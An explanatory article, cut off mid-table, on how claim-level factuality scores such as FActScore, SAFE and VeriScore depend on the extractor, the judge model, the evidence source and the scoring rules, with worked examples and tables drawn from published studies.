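# How claim-by-claim factuality scores depend on the evaluator model and the search tool

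## What the score measures and which parts of the evaluator can change it

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent page in which most statements are true and some are invented. Claim-by-claim factuality scoring is a common way to measure that mixture. A program splits the text into short claims, looks up evidence for each, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and calculates a score from the counts. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and some also use them in training.

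The program itself runs on language models, so any score depends on more than one model. The subject model wrote the text. The extractor, a language model with its prompt (the written instructions it receives), splits the text into claims. The judge, also a language model with its prompt, labels each claim supported or not supported. The judge reads passages from an evidence source, which may be a web search service or a fixed collection such as a copy of Wikipedia.

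### The pipeline on one short biography

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced FActScore, an evaluator that checks biographies against Wikipedia and that later evaluators build on. The paper's annotated data include a sentence from a model-written biography of Ylona Garcia, which states that she has appeared in several TV shows, including ASAP (All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party), Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera, and Maalaala Mo Kaya. Suppose this sentence were the whole biography.

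Extraction splits the text into eight claims. Min and colleagues call these atomic facts, meaning short statements that each contain one piece of information. Human annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several TV shows | Supported |
| Garcia has been on ASAP | Supported |
| The name ASAP is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
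| ASAP is a TV show | Supported |
| Garcia has been on Wansapanataym Presents | Not supported |
| Wansapanataym Presents is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia has been on Maalaala Mo Kaya | Not supported |
| Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show | Irrelevant |

A grader who judged the sentence as a whole would have to call it wrong or use a vague label such as "partly supported". With eight separate claims, the evaluator can credit the appearance in ASAP but not the other two.

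An automated run replaces the annotators with language models. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the original FActScore code does this. The code splits the text into sentences and gives each one to the extractor with a few worked examples chosen for their similarity to it. For each extracted claim, the code searches a copy of Wikipedia using the person's name and the claim together, and keeps the five best-matching passages. (Min and colleagues restrict the search to the person's own article.) The judge receives the passages, then the claim, then the question "True or False?", and the code takes the first "True" or "False" in the reply as the label.

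What remains is arithmetic. Let S be the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. Factual precision is

P = S/T

and for the Garcia text it is 4/8, or 0.50. That figure keeps the two irrelevant claims in T. Min and colleagues evidently do the same, since the label percentages they publish reproduce their published scores only under that rule. Someone who dropped the two claims would get 4/6, or 0.67. An automated judge has no "irrelevant" label to give, and if it answered "True" to both claims the result would be 6/8, or 0.75. The biography is the same in all three cases.

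To score a subject model, FActScore averages P over all the prompts that the model answers and leaves out those it declines.

### From Wikipedia biographies to web search

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind this design: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well for them. The second assumption fits the Garcia example poorly, since "ASAP is a TV show" counts as much as the claim that she appeared in it.

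Other kinds of text need other evidence. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search so that it can score answers on any topic. The change forces extra steps, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, lay out in some detail. FActScore's extractor works through one sentence at a time and may return "She has appeared in ASAP". That does no harm when the search covers only Garcia's own article, but as a web query it is useless. SAFE therefore proceeds as follows:

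1. The extractor splits the text, using FActScore's prompt with a brief task description in front.
2. A language model rewrites each claim to replace pronouns and other vague references with names.
3. A language model checks whether each claim is relevant enough to the question to be worth verifying, and discards the rest.
4. The program searches Google for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. The judge labels the claim against the search results.

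Song and colleagues built the evaluator VeriScore in response. They object mainly that FActScore and SAFE try to verify everything in a text, including statements that no evidence could settle. One of their examples, from an explanatory answer, is that betacyanin is like a superhero cape. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. This excludes advice, opinion and fiction from the count. The extractor also receives up to three sentences before the one it is processing and one after, and it replaces pronouns with names as it extracts claims, so VeriScore needs no separate rewriting step.

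A VeriScore claim can contain more information than a FActScore claim. VeriScore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, which counts as supported only if the evidence supports the founding, the year and the place. If the extractor split the sentence into three claims, it would get partial credit even with the wrong year. Both S and T therefore depend on what the extractor treats as a claim.

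### Recall and F1@K

Precision alone favours answers that make few claims, because a model can score 1.0 by writing one safe sentence. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also reporting the share of prompts the model declined and the average number of claims per answer.

SAFE and VeriScore instead build length into the score. Recall in the ordinary sense would require a list of everything that a good biography of Garcia ought to mention, and such lists rarely exist. The substitute is a target number of supported claims, K. In the notation of Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, recall is

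R = min(1, S/K)

so it rises with each supported claim and stays at 1 once the text has K of them. With K set to 5 for the one-sentence example, R = 4/5 = 0.80. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R) = (2 × 0.50 × 0.80)/(0.50 + 0.80) = 0.62

The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so it is hard to offset poor precision with length. A text with no supported claims scores 0.

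A K of 5 suits a single sentence, and Amatya and colleagues use 20 for full biographies. For each type of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that their extractor finds across all the answers being compared. Their K therefore depends on the extractor and on which other subject models are included in the comparison.

Anyone who implements these formulas should check them against the code. As printed in the VeriScore paper, they divide by the number of claims twice, once in S and again in P, but the accompanying text makes clear that S is a plain count. VeriFastScore is a faster relative of VeriScore that extracts and judges claims in one model call. Both papers call their score F1@K, but *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines recall as min(1, T/K), where T counts all claims, whether or not the evidence supports them. Under this definition,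 the Garcia text would have a recall of 1 and an F1@5 of 0.67.

### What "supported" means

In these evaluators, "supported" means that a particular judge accepted the claim based on the passages a particular evidence source returned. It does not establish that the claim is true. Min and colleagues deliberately define precision relative to a source that readers trust rather than a single global truth.

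A true claim counts against the text whenever the search finds nothing to back it. Min and colleagues cite Hibo Wardere, whose memoir is listed on Google Books but not mentioned on Wikipedia. A biography checked against Wikipedia loses a point for naming the book, just as it would if the model had invented the book. Web search reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. VeriScore's definitions distinguish claims that the search results contradict from claims they leave unresolved, but the score counts both as "unsupported".

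Evaluators can also accept false claims. In another example from Min and colleagues, language-model judges accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. One of those judges was given retrieved passages to read.

A claim can also be unsupported without the subject model having invented it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality, which is agreement with an outside reference, from hallucination, which it defines as inconsistency with the model's training data or input. It gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which answers, after the 2024 Paris Games, that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. A claim-by-claim score would rightly mark this answer down because it is out of date, but the answer is consistent with the model's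 training data.

### The parts that can change

A score depends on both the text and the evaluator's configuration, which consists of the extractor and its prompt, the judge and its prompt, the evidence source, the scoring rules, and the version of each. The three evaluators differed on nearly all of these when they first appeared.

| Part | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | Closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) |
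| What extraction keeps | Every atomic fact | Atomic facts that pass a relevance check | Verifiable claims only |
| Evidence source | English Wikipedia, copy of 1 April 2023 | Google Search | Google Search |
| What the judge reads | Five passages | Search results | Titles, snippets and links of up to ten results |
| Judge | ChatGPT, or a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model | Closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic | GPT-4o |
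| Score | P | F1@K | F1@K |

The names in the top row can refer to more than one version of an evaluator. FActScore had two judges from the start, and users could combine the LLaMA judge with a second check that estimates how likely the words of the claim are, given Wikipedia text. Song and colleagues developed VeriScore with the OpenAI models in the table, then trained two small open models as substitutes, a Mistral 7B extractor and a Llama 3 8B judge. A reader who sees only "a VeriScore of 60" can't tell which extractor or judge produced the number.

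Scoring rules are easy to overlook because they involve no model. They determine whether irrelevant claims stay in T, what K is, whether a refusal counts as zero or is left out of the average, and how to score an answer in which the extractor finds no claims. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of zero. Excluding them would be equally defensible, and would greatly change the score of a model that often replies in one word.

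Versions matter because a part of the evaluator can change while its name stays the same. For example, "ChatGPT" and "Google Search" are services that their owners update. The model gpt-4-0125-preview and a Wikipedia copy dated 1 April 2023 are pinned versions, which means they can be identified exactly and are not silently replaced. The evaluator's versions deserve as much care as the choice of subject model, since changes to the evaluator can shift scores by more than the differences between the models being compared.

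### Three studies of the evaluator

Much of the evidence on how far each part moves the score comes from three studies with quite different designs.

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people of varying fame and nationality and collected a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Annotators corrected the extracted claims and labelled them against Wikipedia. The team used the resulting human scores to test several automated judges, then ran the two best on 6,500 more biographies from twelve models and a set of human-written texts.

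Lage and Ostermann reused that material to test whether freely available models could replace the commercial ones. They tried Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo in each role separately, comparing the extracted claims and the resulting scores with the human annotations. They then paired Olmo as extractor with Gemma as judge and rescored stored biographies from ten of the original subject models, so only the evaluator changed.

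Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) tested five training methods whose inventors say they make models more factual. They applied all five to the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the trained models and the original with one VeriScore configuration. They used 495 biography prompts, with K fixed at 20, and 253 fact-seeking instructions known as Alpaca-Fact, with K fixed at 19. They also rescored the responses with a different evidence source, different values of K and a filter for irrelevant claims, and two of them checked 300 of the automatic labels by hand.

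## Choosing the model and prompt that extract the claims

The extractor determines T, the denominator of factual precision, and the maximum value of S. The same text can therefore get different scores with different extractors, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose one extractor finds 20 claims in a biography and the judge marks 12 of them as supported. Another extractor splits the same biography more finely into 30 claims, and the judge marks 16 as supported. K is 20 in both cases.

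| Extractor | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Finer | 30 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Precision falls and F1@20 rises, although not a word of the biography has changed. The finer extractor adds ten claims and gains four supported ones, a support rate of 40% on the additions. That is below the original 60%, so precision drops. F1@K has a lower bar. As long as S is no greater than K, its formula simplifies to

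F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

and extra claims raise it whenever their support rate is more than half the current F1@K, which here means more than 30%. Once S passes K, F1@K moves in the same direction as precision. Until then, someone who reports F1@K can raise the score just by switching to an extractor that splits more finely. The result also depends on the recall formula. VeriFastScore's version, which counts all claims in recall, gives 0.75 for the coarser list and 0.70 for the finer one.

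### Changing only the prompt

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, using 6,000 of the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of twelve subject models. They extracted claims with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct under several prompts and kept the judge and the Wikipedia passages the same. FActScore's prompt contains seven fixed worked examples plus one that the program picks for its similarity to the sentence being split. The other prompts changed the instruction, the number of examples or the way the examples split their sentences.

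Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on medical text in *MedScore*. They used 300 chatbot rewrites of doctors' replies to questions on Reddit. GPT-4o-mini extracted the claims twice, once with FActScore's prompt and once with a new prompt written for medical answers. The same judge then checked both sets of claims against a medical corpus.

| Texts | Extraction prompt | Claims per text | Mean score |
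|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | FActScore's | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Biographies | FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| Biographies | One fixed example instead of seven | 33.9 | 35.3% |
| Biographies | From the WiCE dataset, with coarser examples | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Biographies | Examples split by hand into very small units | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Medical answers | FActScore's | 28.6 | 45.3% |
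| Medical answers | MedScore's | 13.6 | 63.0% |

On the biographies, how finely the examples were split mattered more than the wording of the instruction or the number of examples, which made little difference. For the last biography prompt, Wanner and colleagues rewrote FActScore's examples by hand so that each claim gave one property of a thing or one relation between two things, an idea they take from Bertrand Russell. The extractor then split claims the same way and returned a third more of them.

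Mean precision looks fairly stable across these prompts. It varied by only 2.3 points, even though the finest prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. F1@K would not be stable, because its recall term depends on the number of supported claims. The coarsest and finest prompts both have 33.0% precision, but they yield roughly 7 and 14 supported claims per biography, so with K at 20, recall would about double.

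The average also doesn't show how the prompt changes the comparison between subject models. GPT-4's biographies scored 55.9% with FActScore's prompt and 51.1% with the finest examples, while those of StableLM 7B, a much weaker model, went from 13.5% to 13.8%. Alpaca 65B led InstructGPT by 3.3 points with FActScore's prompt but trailed it by 0.4 with the WiCE prompt. This reversal may be partly due to FActScore's code, which lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten claims. With the WiCE prompt, Alpaca 65B's biographies averaged only about 11 claims each, so many of them probably had fewer than ten.

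Wanner and colleagues also tried a method in which a grammatical parser breaks the text into fragments and the language model only turns those fragments into sentences. The mean score dropped to 24.1%, and GPT-4 fell from first place to third. The claims this method produced included "Rights are civil", from a mention of civil rights, and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

Changing only the prompt had a much larger effect on the medical answers, 17.7 points. FActScore's prompt extracted "The tests are rare" from a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon", turning a condition into a claim. It also extracted "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical textbook could confirm. The prompt probably did so much worse here because its examples come from biographies, which contain few conditional statements or personal remarks to the reader. However, Huang and colleagues changed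 the instructions, the examples and the amount of surrounding text all at once, so their result can't be attributed to any one of these.

They repeated the test on 10,067 answers written by ordinary Yahoo users and got a similar gap, with scores of 44.5% using FActScore's prompt and 61.3% using their own. This comparison is less clean because their prompt produced no claims for about 10% of the answers, and the average leaves those answers out.

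The size of the gap between the two extraction prompts also depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues had two models judge the claims from the 300 Reddit answers without any passages. The scores for the two prompts differed by 38.5 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 10.8 points with OpenBioLLM, a medical model that accepted many of the malformed claims.

### Changing the model

There is less evidence on the effect of the model alone. Wanner and colleagues replaced the original FActScore's extractor, text-davinci-003, with the cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and compared the results with the published scores. The score changed by less than 2 points for eight of the twelve subject models.

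The other four fell further, and ChatGPT's score dropped from 60.4% to 52.2%. Most of that drop probably comes from refusals ("I'm sorry, I don't have any information on...") rather than the change of extractor. Wanner and colleagues left refusals in the data, whereas the published scores exclude them, and the new extractor split them into claims. When the team removed claims that the source sentence did not support, ChatGPT's score returned to 59.9%. So swapping one OpenAI model for another of the same generation, with the prompt held fixed, seems to lower scores on biographies by about 2 points or less. This may not hold for a swap between unrelated models.

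Lage and Ostermann compared unrelated models, but they measured how closely the extracted claims resembled human-corrected ones, not how much the final score changed. They used BERTScore, which compares two sentences using a language model's numerical representations of the words and so gives credit for paraphrase. For each sentence of a biography, they compared the extracted claims with every human-corrected claim, kept the best match and averaged the results.

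| Extractor | Mean similarity to human-corrected claims |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.867 |
| Olmo | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.813 |
| Qwen | 0.619 |

Lage and Ostermann looked into Qwen's low score of 0.619 and found that the model tended to write out its reasoning along with the claims. They suggest that a better prompt would help, but did not test one. The score therefore mostly reflects a mismatch between model and prompt, and is weak evidence of how well Qwen could split a sentence. They saw no real difference between Gemma and Olmo, and chose Olmo because its developers publish the training data as well as the model.

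For comparing subject models, the variation in Llama 3.1's similarity matters more than its average. Its similarity was 0.888 on ChatGPT's biographies and 0.867 on PerplexityAI's, but only 0.682 on InstructGPT's. If an extractor handles one subject model's writing worse than another's, some of the difference between the two models' scores will come from the extractor.

Similarity to the best-matching claim also leaves out much of what determines a score. For the Ylona Garcia sentence in the previous section, annotators listed eight claims and found four supported. An extractor that returned only "ASAP is a TV show", three times, would get a similarity of 1.0, because each copy matches a human claim exactly, and a precision of 1.0 instead of 0.50. The measure doesn't penalise the seven missing claims or the two duplicates. It also doesn't reliably detect a wrong name or date, since two sentences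 that differ in one word are still very similar. Lage and Ostermann did not run several extractors with one judge, so their table doesn't show how much precision differs between a similarity of 0.867 and one of 0.813.

Song and colleagues compared the claims that GPT-4 and their Mistral 7B substitute for it extracted from 300 test inputs. The outputs were identical in 43.7% of cases, and the mean RougeL, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, was 0.801. Two of the team compared the remaining 169 pairs by hand and found GPT-4 slightly better, though they agreed with each other on only 106 pairs. Mistral sometimes dropped small words that made a claim specific, or combined into one claim what GPT-4 had split into several. It occasionally extracted claims from text after the target sentence, which risks counting them twice when the program reaches that text.

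Exact matching understates how similar two extractors are. In the VeriFastScore evaluation, only 23.7% of claims matched VeriScore's in both wording and label, but 71.6% matched when a language model counted paraphrases as the same claim. The 43.7% for Mistral is therefore best read as a lower bound on its agreement with GPT-4. Song and colleagues do not compare final scores under the two extractors, so anyone who switches from GPT-4 to the Mistral version should rescore a sample with both.

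A strong model can also fail badly if the task is set up poorly. Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o three worked examples, a whole response and about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of search results, and asked it to extract and verify the claims in a single call. It extracted nothing from about 29% of the instances, and its output lacked more than 70% of the claims that VeriScore had found. Their own model, a Llama 3.1 8B trained for the combined task, missed 12% to 15%. When Huang and colleagues had the smaller GPT-4o-mini only extract claims, one sentence at a time, it found at least one in each of their 300 medical answers. The texts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that GPT-4o did badly because of the combined task. An evaluator that relies on prompting alone should extract and judge in separate calls.

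### What the prompt has to settle

**Worked examples.** The extractor imitates its examples, so they should come from the kind of text the user wants to score and split sentences into claims as finely as the user wants. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o draft eight medical examples with FActScore's prompt and then corrected the poor claims by hand, which is little work given the 17.7 points at stake.

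VeriScore gives the model that extracts claims a few sentences of surrounding text. Song and colleagues found that this was sometimes too little context, because writers assume the reader remembers the question or an earlier sentence. For answers to questions, they therefore put the question before those sentences. For other texts, they add the first sentence of any paragraph longer than five sentences.

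Extractors still make errors. One response in the VeriFastScore test set warned that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms". The judge rightly labelled this unsupported, so the subject model lost a point for a claim it had not made. VeriFastScore, which reads the whole response, attributed the rainstorms to the weather and labelled the claim supported. But reading the whole response at once can also cause errors. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore sometimes joined unrelated clauses into a cause and effect that the text did not assert.

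**The chat template.** Current models usually take their input as a conversation in a set format, with general instructions in a "system" message and the task in a "user" message. The original FActScore used models without this format. Lage and Ostermann moved the instruction and the worked example into the system message and added warnings, including one not to repeat facts from that message. This warning is sensible because a claim copied from the worked example would enter T as if the subject model had written it. They did not run the same models without the template, so its effect on the score is unknown. An old prompt adapted to a new model is best treated as a new extractor.

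FActScore's code lets the extractor write up to 128 tokens for each sentence it splits. Claims in FActScore's style averaged about 10 tokens in the medical answers, so there is room for roughly a dozen. Wanner and colleagues split one sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 claims by hand, so an extractor that splits sentences very finely could run out of space partway through, and readers couldn't tell from the final score. A model that writes out its reasoning first could use up the limit before writing any claims. Wanner and colleagues allowed 512 tokens.

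VeriScore's prompt is designed to extract only verifiable claims, so it excludes advice, opinion, fiction, personal experience, hypotheticals and instructions. This rule works as intended on texts that vary widely in factual content. Song and colleagues report 2.08 claims per sentence for biographies and 0.03 for creative stories. Three annotators also preferred the claim lists from VeriScore's prompt to those from SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements, with the same model used for both. But they had been instructed to favour lists with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is VeriScore's own aim, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check.

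The rule can leave out important parts of medical answers, because much of what a doctor writes is advice. One of the Yahoo answers, to a question about losing weight quickly, mentions starvation and laxatives, recommends neither and adds that quick weight loss is never healthy. FActScore's prompt produced nine claims from it, including "The speaker has heard of using laxatives". MedScore's prompt produced three, including that starving oneself is not considered a healthy way to lose weight. VeriScore's trained extractor returned no verifiable claims. Someone evaluating a health chatbot presumably cares most about that advice, so an extractor that drops it is the wrong choice, even if the claims it does extract are clean.

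### Checks to run before trusting an extractor

These checks need a sample of the texts the user intends to score, including some from every subject model. Extractors can return different lists of claims when run again on the same text, so it is worth saving the lists and checking the saved copies.

**Claims per sentence.** The user should divide the number of claims by the number of sentences and compare the result across extractors and subject models. On the same 300 medical answers, FActScore's prompt extracted 4.24 claims per sentence, MedScore's prompt 2.02, and VeriScore's extractor 0.57. No single figure is correct, but gaps this large mean that the extractors are measuring different things. If the ratio is unusual for only one subject model, the user should read that model's claims before comparing its score with other models' scores.

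Every text with no extracted claims is worth inspecting. Some contain nothing to check, such as a Yahoo answer that consists of the word "powder," but in others the extractor missed claims. VeriScore's extractor found nothing in 44 of the 300 medical answers, although each was a rewritten doctor's reply and almost certainly contained something verifiable. If the scoring rule drops such texts from the average, the score describes only the texts in which the extractor found claims.

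**Duplicates.** In the 20-claim example, repeating three supported claims would raise precision from 0.60 to 0.65 and F1@20 from 0.60 to 0.70. Repeating three unsupported claims would lower precision to 0.52. A program can easily find exact copies, but most duplicates are partial. Song and colleagues quote a SAFE list that includes "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum", "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic Museums", and the second claim again with "in the world" added. If Longwood House were not a Napoleonic museum, that one mistake would count as three unsupported claims. A language model can flag such cases by checking whether one claim implies another.

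Automatic filters need checking as well. Huang and colleagues ran MedScore's output through a filter called Core, which removes repeated claims and claims that don't match their source sentence. It cut the average number of claims per answer from 13.6 to 8.2. In a small sample labelled by hand, the share of valid claims barely changed, from 71.8% to 73.1%, so the filter was removing valid claims at about the same rate as invalid ones.

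To find claims that the extractor made up, Wanner and colleagues give the judge the original sentence in place of the Wikipedia passages and ask whether the sentence supports the claim. Between 94% and 98% of claims passed under the six language-model prompts, compared with 86% for the parser-based method. They recommend discarding the claims that fail, so that the extractor's errors don't count against the subject model. If the extractor fills in names from earlier sentences, the judge should see those sentences too, or it will reject claims that the text supports.

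**Missing claims.** An extractor can pass all the checks above and still skip half the text. For this reason, *DecMetrics* (2025), which proposes measures for the quality of extracted claims, scores completeness separately from correctness. In its tests, four versions of a trained extractor were all about 99% correct but only 93% to 94% complete. The surest check is to read a few texts, list the facts by hand and see which ones the extractor left out. Huang and colleagues labelled the claims from just three answers and found that only 14 of the 75 claims from FActScore's prompt were valid. Three answers are too few for a reliable error rate, but they can be enough to reject an extractor.

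## Choosing the model and prompt that judge the claims

After extraction, the judge decides whether the evidence supports each claim. Wrongly rejecting a claim lowers the score and wrongly accepting one raises it, so two judges that make the same number of mistakes can give the same text very different scores.

### A simple model of judge errors

Let p be the true precision of a text, meaning the share of its claims that a careful human checker would label as supported. For brevity, call those claims true and the rest false. If the judge accepts a share s of the true claims and a share f of the false ones, the measured score is

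m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

This is the same as m = f + (s − f)·p, a straight line with slope s − f. A perfect judge has s = 1 and f = 0, so m equals p. The table applies the formula to two imperfect judges and two subject models whose true precisions are 0.60 and 0.70.

| Judge | s | f | Score at p = 0.60 | Score at p = 0.70 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.075 |
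| Strict | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.075 |

The two judges' scores for the same text differ by 15 points, but both judges give a gap of 7.5 points between the subject models. The real gap is 10 points, and each judge multiplies it by s − f, which is 0.75 for both. A lenient or strict judge is therefore acceptable in a paired comparison, where the same judge scores both models. Comparing scores from different judges can reverse the ranking, since the weaker model gets 65.0 from the lenient judge and the stronger model gets 57.5 from the strict one.

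Anyone who knows s and f can solve for the true precision:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

For the lenient judge and the weaker model, this gives (0.65 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.60. The correction works under three conditions:

- The judge accepts true claims more often than false ones, so s is greater than f.
- The estimates of s and f come from claims like the ones in the score, with the same judging prompt and the same kind of evidence.
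- The rates are the same for every subject model, or the user has measured them separately for each.

If the last condition fails, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the weaker model's false claims are unusually plausible, and the lenient judge accepts 40% of them instead of 20%. The weaker model then scores 0.57 + 0.16 = 0.73, above the stronger model's 0.725.

The formula corrects an average precision. Simple substitution doesn't extend it to F1@K, because the recall term stops rising at K supported claims and so depends on how those claims are spread across texts.

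The two kinds of error cancel when p = f/(1 − s + f), which is 0.80 for the lenient judge and 0.20 for the strict one. At a true precision of 0.80, the lenient judge mislabels 8% of the claims but still gives a score of exactly 0.80. A judge's score may therefore match the human score for one subject model and be far from it for another.

### Judges tested on human-labelled biographies

Min and colleagues ran several automated judges on the biographies their annotators had labelled, including ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They tested each of these two with and without Wikipedia passages. In another variant, a claim also had to pass FActScore's optional check on how likely its words are.

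| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Same order as annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 | Yes |
| ChatGPT, with passages and word check | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 | Yes |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 | No |
| Inst-LLaMA, with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 | No |
| Inst-LLaMA, with passages and word check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | Yes |
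| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 | No |

When given no passages, both judges ranked PerplexityAI last, although the annotators had ranked it first. ChatGPT accepted most of what the other two subject models wrote. A judge that relies only on memory is unsuitable here.

Even with passages, Inst-LLaMA overrated ChatGPT's biographies by 17.1 points and so placed them above PerplexityAI's, which it scored almost exactly right. The word check restored the correct order by lowering every score, by 10 to 17 points when Inst-LLaMA was the evaluator and by up to about 11 when ChatGPT was. Someone who turned this check on between two measurements would see a large drop in factual precision unrelated to the subject model.

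Closeness to the human score is a weak test by itself. Labelling claims at random gives every subject model a score of 50, which is 7.5 points from the annotators' figure for InstructGPT, while Inst-LLaMA with passages is 14.1 points away. The random labels are closer even though they contain no information about any text (s = f = 0.5, so the slope is zero).

Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well each judge identified individual unsupported claims, using an F1 score that combines the share of them the judge finds with the share of its rejections that are right. ChatGPT with passages scored 87.5, 80.2 and 65.8 on the three sets of biographies. Inst-LLaMA with passages and the word check scored 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3, but its average precision was closer to the annotators' for two of the three subject models. ChatGPT made fewer mistakes, but most of them were wrong acceptances, which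 pushed its average up. Inst-LLaMA made both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, which largely cancelled out in its average. ChatGPT is the better of the two for finding the false claims in a text, even though Inst-LLaMA gives better averages.

A larger model was not always a better judge either. LLaMA 65B, which had no instruction training, scored 54.6 when judging InstructGPT's claims with passages, while the much smaller Inst-LLaMA scored 78.7.

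### Error rates that change with the subject model

The same table shows that a judge's error rates are not constant. From InstructGPT's biographies to ChatGPT's, the human score rises by 15.8 points and the ChatGPT judge's score rises by 17.5, a slope of 1.11. If the error rates were constant, the slope would be s − f, which can't exceed 1 because s is at most 1 and f is at least 0.

If the ChatGPT judge accepted, say, 95% of the true claims in every set, it would have to accept about 13% of InstructGPT's false claims, 23% of ChatGPT's and 15% of PerplexityAI's to produce the published scores.

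Some of the excess slope may come from how the claims were extracted. The automated judges labelled the claims that InstructGPT extracted, while the annotators labelled a list that human experts had revised, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

Lage and Ostermann ran a second test on the same biographies. They gave four openly available models the passages and apparently used the annotators' own claims, which would remove that complication. The last column is the gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI.

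| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

The paper's text and table disagree about the sign of the errors, but the scores clearly show that Olmo rated all three subject models too high, by 11 to 25 points. Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma as their judge because its errors had the smallest total size, which is sensible for anyone who needs accurate absolute scores. For comparing subject models, Olmo was not much worse than Llama 3.1, since it kept their order and preserved nearly as much of the gap between them.

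Qwen calls for the most caution as a judge. Its score was within 0.3 points of the annotators' on InstructGPT's biographies, closer than any other model's, but 18.9 points off on PerplexityAI's. A user who validated judges only on InstructGPT's biographies would have picked Qwen, even though it shrinks score differences the most.

The judges' error rates were not constant. Constant rates would shrink the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT by the same factor as the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, but the two factors differ for every judge. Gemma's slope is 0.71 for the first gap and 0.55 for the second, and Olmo's falls from 0.72 to 0.30. All four judges were relatively hard on PerplexityAI. The scores aren't enough to establish why, but the mix of claims did differ. Annotators had marked more than half of the claims that count against PerplexityAI as irrelevant, compared with about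 a quarter for the other two subject models.

### The same judge on other kinds of text

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined this instability across a wider range of texts, including summaries and answers to questions. It tested five judges on 14 sets of human-labelled claims from these texts. Each claim came with a document to check it against, so the results concern only judging, not search.

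Two of the judges, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, an open model trained to check claims against documents, had almost the same average balanced accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims that a judge accepts and the share of false claims that it rejects. In the notation above it is (s + 1 − f)/2, so s − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Balanced accuracy therefore determines how much a judge shrinks gaps, but not whether its scores are high or low.

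| Claims from | GPT-4-turbo: s | GPT-4-turbo: f | Bespoke-7B: s | Bespoke-7B: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responses (FactCheck-GPT) | 74.4% | 14.5% | 64.7% | 9.3% |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 93.1% | 27.2% | 91.8% | 21.4% |
| Answers to expert questions (ExpertQA) | 68.5% | 46.9% | 53.2% | 33.2% |
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 97.8% | 71.2% | 94.0% | 69.5% |

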